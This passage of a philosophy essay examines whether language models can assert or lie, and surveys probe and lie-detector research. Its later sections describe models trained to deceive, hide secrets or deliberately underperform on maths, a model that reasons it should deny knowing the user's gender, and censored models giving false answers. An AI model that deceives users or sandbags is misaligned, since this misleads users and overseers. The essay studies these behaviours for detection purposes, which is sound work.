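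If this extends to Stella's classroom, her addition should sound better to pupils who take the first half as the textbook's view. That would fit the proposals that she speaks for her school or means "according to the best available evidence". It would not help Martin, the juror, who answers a friend's question in the street.

In a study that Bauer (2026) announced in *Talk*, Pascale Willemsen and Lucien Baumgartner asked 1,200 people about moral versions of the paradox. Participants found it largely acceptable to call an action wrong while denying that one disapproves of it. Willemsen and Baumgartner conclude that moral statements do not express disapproval the way ordinary statements express belief. People therefore seem to object specifically to a missing belief, not to just any missing attitude, which fits the belief norm. But hearers cannot tell from a bare sentence such as "It is raining,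 but I don't think that" whether the speaker has good evidence of rain, so they could dislike the sentence and still approve of Stella.

### Twelve models and a closed gate

Zheng and colleagues put similar questions to 12 language models in October 2026. Eleven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, and the twelfth was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Each answered both with and without *reasoning*, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers adapted the skywalk case to explain the problem, but tested the models on 200 plainer claims. For example, Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and the model answers whether what she says makes sense.

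When pooled, the models ranked the sentences as people did, with the Moorean sentence between an ordinary sentence and a contradiction. Rewording the Moorean sentence generally made little difference, so the models were not just recognising familiar wording. With reasoning, the Qwen models and Haiku mostly rejected it, while the K2 and Gemma models still accepted it about half the time.

The researchers then had Robin read the first half of the sentence aloud instead of asserting it. A teacher asks each pupil to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet has "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Compared with a version in which she speaks for herself, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. In the same classroom, acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by 6 and 15 points, and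 acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half Robin does not read, changed by −4 and 10 points. Some of the 40-point rise therefore probably came from the setting, but most of the effect depended on whether Robin was reading or asserting.

### When Robin's evidence and belief conflict

Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework to see which norm the models expect Robin to follow. In this framework, a speaker chooses the words that best convey her situation, and a listener considers which situations would have led her to choose them. The researchers required the speaker to follow either the belief norm or the justification norm. They then compared these imaginary speakers with the models' expectations of Robin, looking only at which remarks were possible in each case.

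The two norms usually allow the same remarks, because people usually believe what their evidence supports. They differ when, for example, Robin has just seen that the side gate is closed but can't shake the belief that it is open. She may say that the gate is open under the belief norm, but under the justification norm she may say that it is closed, and even add that she doesn't believe it.

Each model rated how likely Robin was to make each of four remarks, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how four of the models, using reasoning, divided their ratings in this situation, averaged over 50 claims like the one about the gate. The remaining 17% to 21% went to "I don't know whether the side gate is closed."

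| Robin's remark | Belief norm | Justification norm | Haiku 5.5 | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B | K2 3.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed" | forbids | allows | 12% | 5% | 9% | 8% |
| "The side gate is not closed" | allows | forbids | 61% | 74% | 67% | 48% |
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | forbids | allows | 7% | 2% | 3% | 27% |

All 12 models treated the remark that matches Robin's belief as a real possibility, though the result for the smallest K2 model was unclear without reasoning. Across the study's 12 situations, the Qwen and Gemma models and Haiku agreed more with the belief norm than with the justification norm. With reasoning, the K2 models agreed equally with both, and three of the four answered that Robin might well make the Moorean remark.

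Zheng and colleagues also reversed the question by giving each model a remark and asking how likely it was that Robin had been in each situation when she made it. Most of the models that had ruled out the Moorean remark when Robin's evidence and belief conflicted now treated that same conflict as a likely explanation for the remark. The researchers conclude that the models do not base their interpretations of Robin's remarks on their predictions of what she would say.

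This conclusion depends partly on what counts as ruling a remark out. The researchers ignored ratings below a cut-off, which they set for each model using two easy situations in which Robin's evidence and belief agree. Haiku's 7% fell below its cut-off but was well above the 1% it gave the same remark when Robin had no evidence and no view. Even when a remark is unlikely, someone who learns that Robin made it should look for the situations in which it was most likely. Haiku did roughly that, giving its highest ratings to this situation and a similar one, so its two sets of answers are less inconsistent than they first appear.

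The models' written reasoning gives the researchers' conclusion some independent support, although such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer. Without a story, the models rejected the Moorean sentence in 70% of the reasoning texts by citing Moore's paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. When they read about Robin's check and her nagging feeling, they accepted the sentence in about 89% of the texts, mostly after reinterpreting it, for instance as an expression of inner conflict. The researchers found no text in which a model worked out what Robin may assert from her evidence and her belief.

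### From Robin to selfless speakers

The models' apparent preference for the belief norm is weak evidence against Stella or Sebastian. Zheng and colleagues asked what Robin was *likely* to say, and most people say what they believe whether or not a norm requires it. A model could therefore predict that Robin will call the gate open and still judge that she ought to call it closed. Even asking what she *should* say might not settle the matter. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, question whether such answers reveal what people think a speaker may properly assert.

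Robin also has no pupils or patients, and nothing in the story gives her a reason to put the evidence before her own view. Lackey's non-belief condition requires that the disbelief not rest on evidence, but Robin's may, because the story adds that the gate has always been open at this time of day. That is a poor reason to distrust what she saw a minute ago, but it is still evidence. A closer test would give the models Sebastian's story and ask whether he may tell the parents that there is no link, and whether he may add that he doesn't believe it.

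A model's predictions about Robin also don't show which norm, if any, governs its own answers. A model could expect a frightened tourist to call the skywalk unsafe and still answer from the inspection reports when a user asks about it. People seem to hold a model's sentences to the same standard as a person's in at least one respect. In experiments by Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández, the Moorean sentences ranked between contradictions and ordinary sentences whether the speaker was a human or an artificial agent such as ChatGPT.

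## The airport announcement: can a machine assert anything?

Suppose an airport loudspeaker announces that the flight to Oslo is boarding at gate 12. If an employee is speaking, she seems to be asserting it. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller asked why the same words should not be an assertion when a computer produces them. The computer's announcement sounds the same and has the same purpose, and Freiman and Miller think it gives passengers knowledge in the same way.

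A model that asserts nothing cannot make a selfless assertion. Nor can it lie under most recent definitions, which treat a lie as an insincere assertion. It could still mislead people, as a signpost does after someone has turned it round. So before asking whether a model resembles Stella, we have to ask whether it can assert anything, as the employee can and the signpost cannot.

### A speaker with something to lose

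In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for anything capable of assertion. Its outputs must have a *descriptive function*, which means roughly that their purpose is to be true or informative. Those it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement, because its outputs only have to be likely continuations of a text. Developers may give a model's outputs a descriptive function by fine-tuning it for correctness, or for "groundedness", which roughly means sticking to reliable sources. But Butlin and Viebahn think that even these fine-tuned models fail the second requirement.

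The sanction in question is a loss of credibility. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, report that it involves three conditions: hearers track how credible the speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet the first condition, since users can learn how often a chatbot is right. They may meet the second, since developers use people's ratings to shape later answers.

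To show why the third condition is needed, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when it gives a wrong reading. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but complaints cannot hurt it, and it doesn't seem to assert anything about the temperature. A chatbot would differ from the thermometer only if it had interests, which probably requires it to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its surroundings. Butlin and Viebahn found no interests in LaMDA and Sparrow, early chatbots from Google and DeepMind.

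The third condition looks too strict for some human speakers. A dying man who tells a stranger where he hid some money has nothing to lose if the stranger thinks him unreliable, but he is surely making an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that a speaker need only be the kind of being that sanctions can hurt. Their verdict on machines would then depend on whether machines have interests, which has become harder to judge since LaMDA. A model that keeps working round obstacles to finish a long task behaves as though it cares about the outcome, but it is as hard to tell whether it does care as whether it believes anything.

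Neither requirement mentions belief, so a chatbot with interests could assert a claim that its activations contradict, and we could then ask whether it was being insincere. If Butlin and Viebahn are right about current chatbots, that question doesn't arise. A model whose text contradicts what its activations encode would be faulty but not lying, like a thermometer whose display doesn't match its sensor.

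### From toddlers to chatbots

Williams and Bayne begin with reasons to think that chatbots assert. One is that chatbots are informative, and people keep using them for that reason. They also seem to switch between speech acts, since they can ask questions, quote people and play games. Users complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" if it invents a court case in answer to a legal question, but not if it invents one for a short story, which suggests that users take only the first as a claim. When someone challenges a chatbot, it usually defends what it said, gives reasons or takes it back.

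Williams and Bayne then consider four objections: that chatbots don't understand their words, that they lack beliefs and intentions, that they can't think about what their hearers think, and that they don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. The belief requirement they discuss is modest, because liars assert what they don't believe. A speaker needs at most to be capable of believing or disbelieving what she asserts.

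They conclude that chatbots are *proto-asserters*, which partly meet many of the conditions for assertion. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" She is on her way to asserting, just as a child who takes a few hesitant steps is on her way to walking. A chatbot may partly understand "red" from how people use the word, as a blind person can, and it grasps the norms of assertion much better than a toddler does. The self-correcting thermometer doesn't qualify as a proto-asserter, because it cannot defend its readings, switch to asking questions or understand what it displays.

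The philosophers Green and Michel hold that asserting, like promising or betting, is something a person either does or does not do. Williams and Bayne can answer that a child may acquire an ability gradually even if each exercise of it is all or nothing. That answer defends the idea of a proto-asserter, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot that says vaccines are safe has asserted that they are.

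Tiehen has more recently defended the objection about hearers' thoughts in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*. He argues that language models cannot perform speech acts because understanding other minds requires a causal theory of them, and models cannot learn or understand causal relations. Williams and Bayne concede that models reason unreliably about what others think, though they rely on studies published by 2024, which are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They add that children under three arguably can't reason about others' thoughts either, and that adults often talk without doing so. Tiehen's premise about causation is also doubtful. *Causal Tongue-Tie* reported that a model's activations can encode the right answer to a causal question even when its text is wrong, although encoding an answer does not amount to understanding it.

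A conflict between a model's text and its activations matters more on Williams and Bayne's view than on Butlin and Viebahn's. Williams and Bayne think models probably have internal states somewhat like beliefs, and they cite experiments in which shifting a model's activations made it treat false statements as true. If they are right, a model whose text contradicts such a state comes close to making an insincere assertion.

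The conflict between a model's text and its internal evidence may even make the model look more like a speaker. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that machines assert only in an impoverished sense, because assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". A machine that could only print out its internal state would fail this test. A model whose text can depart from its internal state meets part of it, but it is still an open question whether the model has beliefs and decides to depart from them.

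Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who can talk, much as children pretend that a cardboard box is a fire engine. On this view, the character can assert things and presumably lie, but no machine does either. Williams and Bayne object that the only real difference between a chatbot and a calculator would then be that the chatbot is a better prop for make-believe.

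### Closing the tab on a chatbot

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies to Freiman and Miller that passengers do not get knowledge from the computer in the way they get it from the employee. Almotahari reserves the word "assertion" for speech that passes on knowledge as part of a joint inquiry, and accepts that people also use it more loosely. The argument has six steps:

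1. A cooperative speaker must have *discursive respect* for the hearer, which is a disposition to give the hearer's goal in the conversation its proper weight and to speak accordingly.
2. Present-day language models cannot have discursive respect.
3. So they cannot be cooperative speakers.
4. A speaker can assert only if she is able to pass on knowledge in the way that the best assertions do.
5. Only someone able to be a cooperative speaker can pass on knowledge in that way.
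6. So present-day language models cannot assert.

Liars do assert on this account, because they have the ability to cooperate and exploit it.

Almotahari defends the second step by arguing that respect within a joint activity must be mutual, since otherwise one person takes advantage of the other. If you ask a lost stranger at a station whether she needs help, then walk off while she is answering, you treat her badly. But if you close the browser tab while a chatbot is replying, you owe it nothing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no respect for you, because otherwise you would owe it some in return. Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to video game players who dislike hurting a dog they know isn't real.

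This inference is open to doubt. Imagine a travel assistant that works out what each passenger needs to know, checks the departures list before it answers and sends a correction if the gate changes. It seems to have the disposition described in the first step, or a very similar one. We may owe it nothing only because we can't treat it unfairly. If so, respect must go both ways only between participants who can treat each other unfairly.

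Almotahari replies that a state that creates no obligations cannot play the role of respect. But part of that role is to explain why hearers may trust a speaker, and Almotahari says they would lose this justification if they learned that the speaker was indifferent to their goal. Learning that nobody could wrong the travel assistant would not give a passenger that kind of reason to trust it less.

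Almotahari also takes models' false statements as evidence that they lack respect for hearers, because models are trained to produce plausible text whether or not it is true. This is a better description of pretraining than of fine-tuning for correctness.

This argument depends little on belief, and Almotahari says it is compatible with models having beliefs and knowledge. A model could therefore believe one thing, print another and still not lie, because it would not have asserted anything. The account fits the human cases better. When Sebastian tells the parents that vaccines do not cause autism, he shows discursive respect clearly by putting their need for the truth ahead of his own state of mind. He falls short of Almotahari's best cases only because, on the usual view, he does not know that what he says is true.

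Almotahari also questions whether models understand truth at all, using an idea from Michael Dummett. Someone who can sort final chess positions into wins and other results doesn't understand what winning is unless they also know that players try to win. Similarly, someone who understands truth must know that speakers aim at it, and Almotahari thinks only a speaker with discursive respect knows how to pursue that aim.

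If Dummett is right, a probe can show only part of what it takes to understand truth. In the small model that Villuri and his co-authors studied, the activations distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones, but this distinction had no effect on the model's answers.

### Changing the concept

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, suspect that theories of assertion rely too heavily on features peculiar to humans. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550. They ask what would make the program's output an assertion that Lucie is a high risk, instead of merely a representation of her as one. Philosophers have defined assertion by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it. Cappelen and Dever predict that these theories will not fit machines until someone replaces their human details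 with something more abstract. Among the resulting concepts of assertion, they would choose the one that gives a machine's hearers the most knowledge, which is why they find the knowledge norm tempting.

They do not carry out the project. Cappelen doubts that there is a category of assertion, and Dever sympathises with the view that a speaker who predicates a property of something is already committed to its having that property. Williams and Bayne are pessimistic about the project because someone would have to build the new theory and then show that it improves on existing ones.

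The proposal also leaves open whether a machine needs beliefs. If knowledge requires belief, a machine must have beliefs to comply with the knowledge norm. But a concept designed for the benefit of hearers could omit this requirement, as Willard-Kyle's norm does. A conflict between a model's text and its activations would then matter only as evidence of which answers people can trust.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in their later work, *Going Whole Hog*, where they defend the claim that systems like ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. If so, a chatbot could presumably assert, lie and speak selflessly in the same sense as a person. When its text and activations disagreed, it would be hard to decide which expressed its belief. Cappelen and Dever reject arguments that start from low-level computational details, so they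 might give more weight to what the model consistently says and does than to a probe's result.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model's text cannot contradict its activations, because the text has no literal meaning, even though readers interpret it as if it did.

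Williams and Bayne think models may have something like intentions. They cite experiments in which researchers made a model start or stop a task, such as translating into Spanish, by changing a compact pattern in its activations. The pattern guides what the model does, as an intention would. But a state that makes a model translate is very different from an intention to mean something by a word.

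### When the company speaks

In 2013 Philip Nickel proposed that people or companies, if anyone, are responsible for what machines say. He compared a machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy a bag of flour. She asks for the flour, but the request is her father's. Nickel thought it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise or an assertion.

This proxy view offers a simple answer to the loudspeaker puzzle. On this view, the airport makes the assertion, whether an employee or a computer reads out the prepared announcement. So the comparison between them doesn't support the idea that machines assert, because the employee wasn't asserting anything on her own behalf.

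It is harder to say who speaks through a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody writes or approves its sentences. Green and Michel discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses each one. Williams and Bayne point out that such cases are special. A company that warns users to check its chatbot's answers has hardly endorsed them all. The view that whoever deploys the system is the speaker works even less well for an open-weight model that someone runs on her own computer, since she would seem to be making assertions to herself.

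A press officer who answers questions in her own words has more freedom than someone who reads from a script. Butlin and Viebahn think she makes assertions herself, about what her employer believes. A chatbot also composes its own answers, so it is more like the press officer than the script reader. But then it must itself meet the requirements for assertion, which the proxy view was supposed to avoid.

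In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr objects that a company is responsible for its product but not for each thing the product says. He imagines Alexa 2.0, an assistant that keeps learning from its owner and comes with a warning that it will make mistakes. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. If it tells her that the sun is shining when it isn't, she has no such complaint against Amazon. Yet someone who asserts something is normally responsible to the hearer for its truth. Löhr concludes that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to cover chatbots or accept that they do not really speak, and he prefers the first option.

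Courts have held chatbot owners responsible for particular statements their chatbots made. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a decision by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany. The court held a medical practice liable for misrepresentations that its website's chatbot made to consumers, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. A Canadian decision from 2024 was similar.

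These decisions do not show that the practice *asserted* what its chatbot said, because it could be liable for a statement it didn't assert, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite. But DLA Piper takes them as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like the fixed text on a website, which a company normally asserts. Löhr could accept that a business asserts what its advertising chatbot says and still deny that Amazon asserts what Alexa says about the weather.

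Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify beliefs or actions only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This requirement would be too strong for instruments, because a thermometer can justify a belief about the temperature even after its maker has gone bankrupt. It is more plausible for claims that people accept on someone's word.

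The proxy view resembles the mouthpiece reading of Stella. But the scientists behind Stella's lesson know that humans evolved, whereas perhaps nobody at a company has an opinion on what its chatbot has just told a user. The mouthpiece reading also failed for Stella at home with her own children. The nearest equivalent for a model is a copy running on someone's own computer, which is also the hardest case for the proxy view.

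If the company is the speaker, its beliefs, not the model's activations, determine whether an answer is sincere. A company does not lie merely because its press officer privately doubts its statement, or because its chatbot's activations contradict what the chatbot writes. It would lie through the chatbot if it trained the model to give answers that the company knew to be false. If it instead trained the model to follow the evidence on questions that nobody at the company had considered, it would have no belief about the answers. Its assertions still would not be selfless, because Lackey's evidence condition requires the speaker to be aware of the evidence.

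## Models trained to misstate what their internals encode

Assuming a chatbot can make assertions of its own, one trained to give false answers while its activations still encode the true ones looks more like a liar than Stella or Sebastian, who at least say what the evidence supports. But most definitions of lying require the speaker to believe that what she says is false, so we need to know whether a model believes what its activations encode. Much of the evidence on that comes from probes.

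### How a probe works

To train a probe, a researcher gives a model statements she knows to be true or false and records its activations for each one. A real model produces thousands of these numbers at every step, but two are enough to show the method. The table uses made-up numbers.

| Purpose | Statement | Activations | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Paris is in France (true) | 3, 1 | 8 |
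| Training | Ice is frozen water (true) | 5, 3 | 12 |
| Training | Rome is in Spain (false) | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Training | Fish have feathers (false) | 1, 4 | −1 |
| Testing | Cows eat grass (true) | 4, 4 | 8 |
| Testing | Mercury is a metal (true) | 2, 3 | 3 |
| Testing | The sun is cold (false) | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Testing | Cats lay eggs (false) | 0, 2 | −2 |

One simple method takes the average activations of the true training statements, (4, 2), and subtracts the average of the false ones, (1, 3). The result is (3, −1), so the probe multiplies the first activation by 3 and subtracts the second. The true training statements then score 10 on average and the false ones score 0, and the researcher sets the cut-off halfway, at 5.

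The probe classifies three of the four new statements correctly, but it classifies "Mercury is a metal" as false because that statement scores only 3. Its ranking is still perfect, since both true statements score higher than both false ones. Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The AUROC here is 1, and guessing would give 0.5. With a cut-off of 2.5, the probe would have classified all four statements correctly.

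### When a signal is not a belief

People often say the true statements in this example but not the false ones, so a probe trained on them might respond to how familiar a statement is. To find out, the researcher would have to test it on common falsehoods such as "We use only ten per cent of our brains". Probes do fail on new data, and in EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, which looks back on a lie-detection contest, all five probes tested gave significantly inverted readings on at least one new dataset.

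Even a signal that matches the truth perfectly may not be a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs about it. They add that a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Pretraining only adjusts a model's internal states to predict text, so a false state that helps with prediction is not defective. On this argument, a pretrained model has no beliefs. But fine-tuning can also reward truthful answers, and Hofweber and his colleagues think this could turn some of the model's states into beliefs.

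The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four more practical criteria in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). A pattern in a model's activations is more like a belief the better it meets them:

- **Accuracy:** the pattern is mostly right about matters on which the model had good information.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts fit together, so if it marks "Rome is in Spain" as false, it marks "Rome is not in Spain" as true.
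- **Uniformity:** the same pattern marks truth in different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- **Use:** the model relies on the pattern when it produces its answers.

The last criterion needs care when a model's answers are false, because a model that relied on the truth in the ordinary way would state it. But liars also rely on what they believe, as when a man hiding a friend in the attic tells the police to look in the cellar. Similarly, a model could use the truth to produce a false answer, or use it in other tasks. If it does neither, there is little reason to treat the encoded truth as the model's own view.

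The philosopher David Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. He leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs, which lets us postpone that question for these models. A probe's result alone cannot establish a quasi-belief, because quasi-beliefs depend on behaviour. What the model says and does in other settings is better evidence.

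### Alice and Bob

The classic controlled experiment is by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight small models on each. They trained the models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error if it contained Bob. In the addition set, models given Bob's name are trained to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 21 + 24 = 55. In another set, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, they are trained to answer based only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

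The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts alone. On those prompts, the right answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. Bob's prompts can show which one it learned, because there the two can differ. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own activations. When the model gave Bob's answer, probes on the middle layers usually picked out the right answer, though probes on later layers sometimes picked out Bob's.

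The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful prompts. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. A probe that had learned Bob's answers ranked true statements above false ones only 53% of the time, and one that had learned the right answers on Alice's prompts did so 87% of the time. The best probe reached 79% on Bob's prompts, about three quarters of the way from 53% to 87%. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later tested this kind of method in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and found no technique that coped reliably with three realistic difficulties.

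These probes were accurate, but Mallen and colleagues trained separate ones for each set of questions, so they did not show that a single pattern marks truth in both sums and book titles. When they varied the wording of the prompts for one of the models, the share of the gap that their probes recovered fell from 63% to 41% on average. When they gave probes random weights and used labelled examples to decide whether a high score meant true or false, the probes did reasonably well surprisingly often.

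Bob's rules also show why a probe's success in recovering the right answer is poor evidence that the model uses that answer. To recognise 55 as the sum of 21 and 24 with the first digit raised by one, a model must in some form work out that the sum is 45. But it can apply Bob's rule for implication by noticing the word "not", without working out whether one sentence implies another. The addition model therefore probably uses the right answer to produce the wrong one, while the implication model may not use the right answer at all. Yet the best type of probe recovered about as much of the gap for implication (86%) as for addition (81%).

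Bob's answers probably don't misstate anything, either. Some of the prompts ask what Bob *thinks*, such as whether he thinks a certain city is a state capital. If Bob makes systematic mistakes, "Yes" may correctly report his opinion. Other prompts only attach his name to the question, and a model that answers them as Bob would is like an actor playing someone who is bad at arithmetic. The experiment shows that the truth can remain readable in a model that gives false answers, but the model would be lying only if it gave those answers as its own.

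### Models with a secret to keep

A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might be lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) in *Did you lie?* mention two other possibilities. The model might have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might have learned the answer as a reflex. The difference matters when testing a lie detector because, as Smith and Chughtai (2025) argued, such a test needs clear examples of both honesty and deception.

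Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive or to hide something. In most families, they found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Several of the teams that built these models had checked only that the models showed the intended behaviour.

The institute's researchers then trained 13 models of their own from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Some assume that the user is a woman, others that the user is a man, and they deny the assumption when asked. Others invent academic citations or deliberately do badly on maths questions written in English. To make each model, the researchers instructed the original model to follow the secret behaviour and collected its responses. Another model lightly edited the responses, and the researchers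 then fine-tuned the original model on them without the instruction.

One model that assumes the user is a woman translated "I was very pleased with the trip" into French with the feminine form *contente*. When the user asked whether it believed she was male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew she was female and should deny this, then answered that it had no information about her gender. This is better evidence of a belief than a probe could provide, because the same information affects both the translation and the denial. In unfamiliar situations where gender mattered, models based on the older Qwen model assumed the intended gender 60% of the time, and those based on the newer one did so 78% of the time. An earlier model that another team had trained to treat users as women still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

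The researchers tried four lie detectors on these models and on models simply told to lie. One was an ordinary probe on the model's answer. Another probed the activations at the model's reply to "Did you lie?" A third used 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and checked whether the model's probabilities of saying yes followed a pattern typical of lying. The table gives the detectors' typical *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, on which guessing would score 50%.

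| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

The fourth detector, a separate language model that read the written reasoning, scored 82% on the trained models. But the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the secret, which gave this detector an advantage.

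Part of the drop in the first probe's accuracy comes from its cut-off. The probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time, down from 91%, so it separated the two better than its near-chance accuracy suggests. The second probe's decline seems to come from the training itself. That probe scored 85% when the researchers put the secret about gender in the prompt instead of training it into the model, while the other two methods in the table did badly even then.

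A cut-off can also make a detector look better than it is. An earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the study's published code did not set the cut-off as the study described. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73%.

A deeper problem is that these tests are circular. To show that a model believes what it denies, researchers need a way to detect the belief, which is already a kind of lie detector. The tests therefore exclude any model that lies without revealing the belief in its reasoning, behaviour or activations.

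### Asking instead of probing

In November 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested several ways of detecting lies and of making dishonest models honest. They used five settings, three of which involved models they had trained to lie. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, asking a model whether its own statement was true gave an AUROC of 0.82, higher than truth probes achieved. The best method, asking a version of the model with extra honesty training, reached only 0.88.

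The same researchers fine-tuned their models to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception. The models' average rate of honest answers in the five settings rose from 27% to 52%, and adding prompting raised it to 65%. The new training examples were unrelated to the facts that the models had been trained to deny, so the models must have retained those facts through the earlier training.

Training models specifically to confess has been less successful. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (August 2026) described an experiment with models that lied under pressure without special training to lie. They asked a question neutrally, then again with a threat, a role to play or some other pressure, and looked for contradictions. Some of their scenarios came from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which also separates whether a model says what it believes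 from whether it is right. It found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned models to answer the question "Did you lie?". AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. A much larger model without this training reached 0.98 or more when asked the same question.

Their three explanations for the failure are also reasons to doubt that every false answer was a lie. A model may have no access to the process that produced its answer, so when it explains itself, it makes up a plausible reason without hiding the real one. The false answer may be a reflex. Or the pressure may have changed what the model believes, as when it plays a company's spokesman and answers in that role. Labelling the answers was also difficult. When the researchers had another model check which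 ones were lies, it changed about a quarter of the labels.

### Censored Chinese models

Researchers had set up all of these models to mislead people. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied models that developers had released for ordinary use. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When users ask about these topics, the models often refuse, change the subject or say something false, but occasionally they answer correctly.

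The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 on which the model Qwen3-32B was least accurate. They used ten of these to adjust their methods and 90 for the main tests. Because they chose questions likely to produce falsehoods, their figures do not measure how often the models mislead people in general. They compiled a list of more than 1,500 true facts by asking an uncensored American model each question 20 times, keeping facts that came up at least three times, and having a second American model check them.

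An outside model also scored the answers from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and noted any that contradicted a listed fact. The uncensored model scored 94 and contradicted a fact in 4% of its answers. The table shows how five censored models did when given the question alone and when given it after 16 unrelated questions that they had answered truthfully.

| Model | Score, question alone | Answers that contradict a fact | Score after 16 examples | Answers that contradict a fact |
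|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43 | 37% | 66 | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17 | 45% | 26 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15 | 38% | 77 | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 27 | 44% | 75 | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 44% | 51 | 31% |

The examples contained nothing about the sensitive topics, so the additional facts must have come from the models. The examples may not have worked by encouraging honesty, since filling the prompt with ordinary conversation also helped. The researchers suspect that a long context weakens the effect of the censorship training. The examples barely helped Qwen3-VL-8B, but fine-tuning it on honest answers about other subjects worked much better. Over ten attempts at each question, the share of the listed facts that it stated correctly rose from 26% to 73%.

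Another successful method is harder to interpret. The researchers had the model continue a document they had written, in which a censored Chinese AI gives an evasive answer and an analyst then introduces the reply of an "Unbiased AI". DeepSeek-R1's score rose to 83. But a language model can also continue a conspiracy theorist's post, and that isn't evidence that it believes what it writes. The model may have encoded only what an unbiased AI, or a Western newspaper, would say. The answers it gives as itself, after the examples or the honesty training, are better evidence of a quasi-belief.

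The models' judgements of their own answers are also good evidence of whether those answers are truthful. When the researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own responses as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones. An uncensored model did slightly better, at 90% and 6%. When they asked Qwen3-32B whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased, it answered yes for 78% of the untruthful responses and 27% of the truthful ones.

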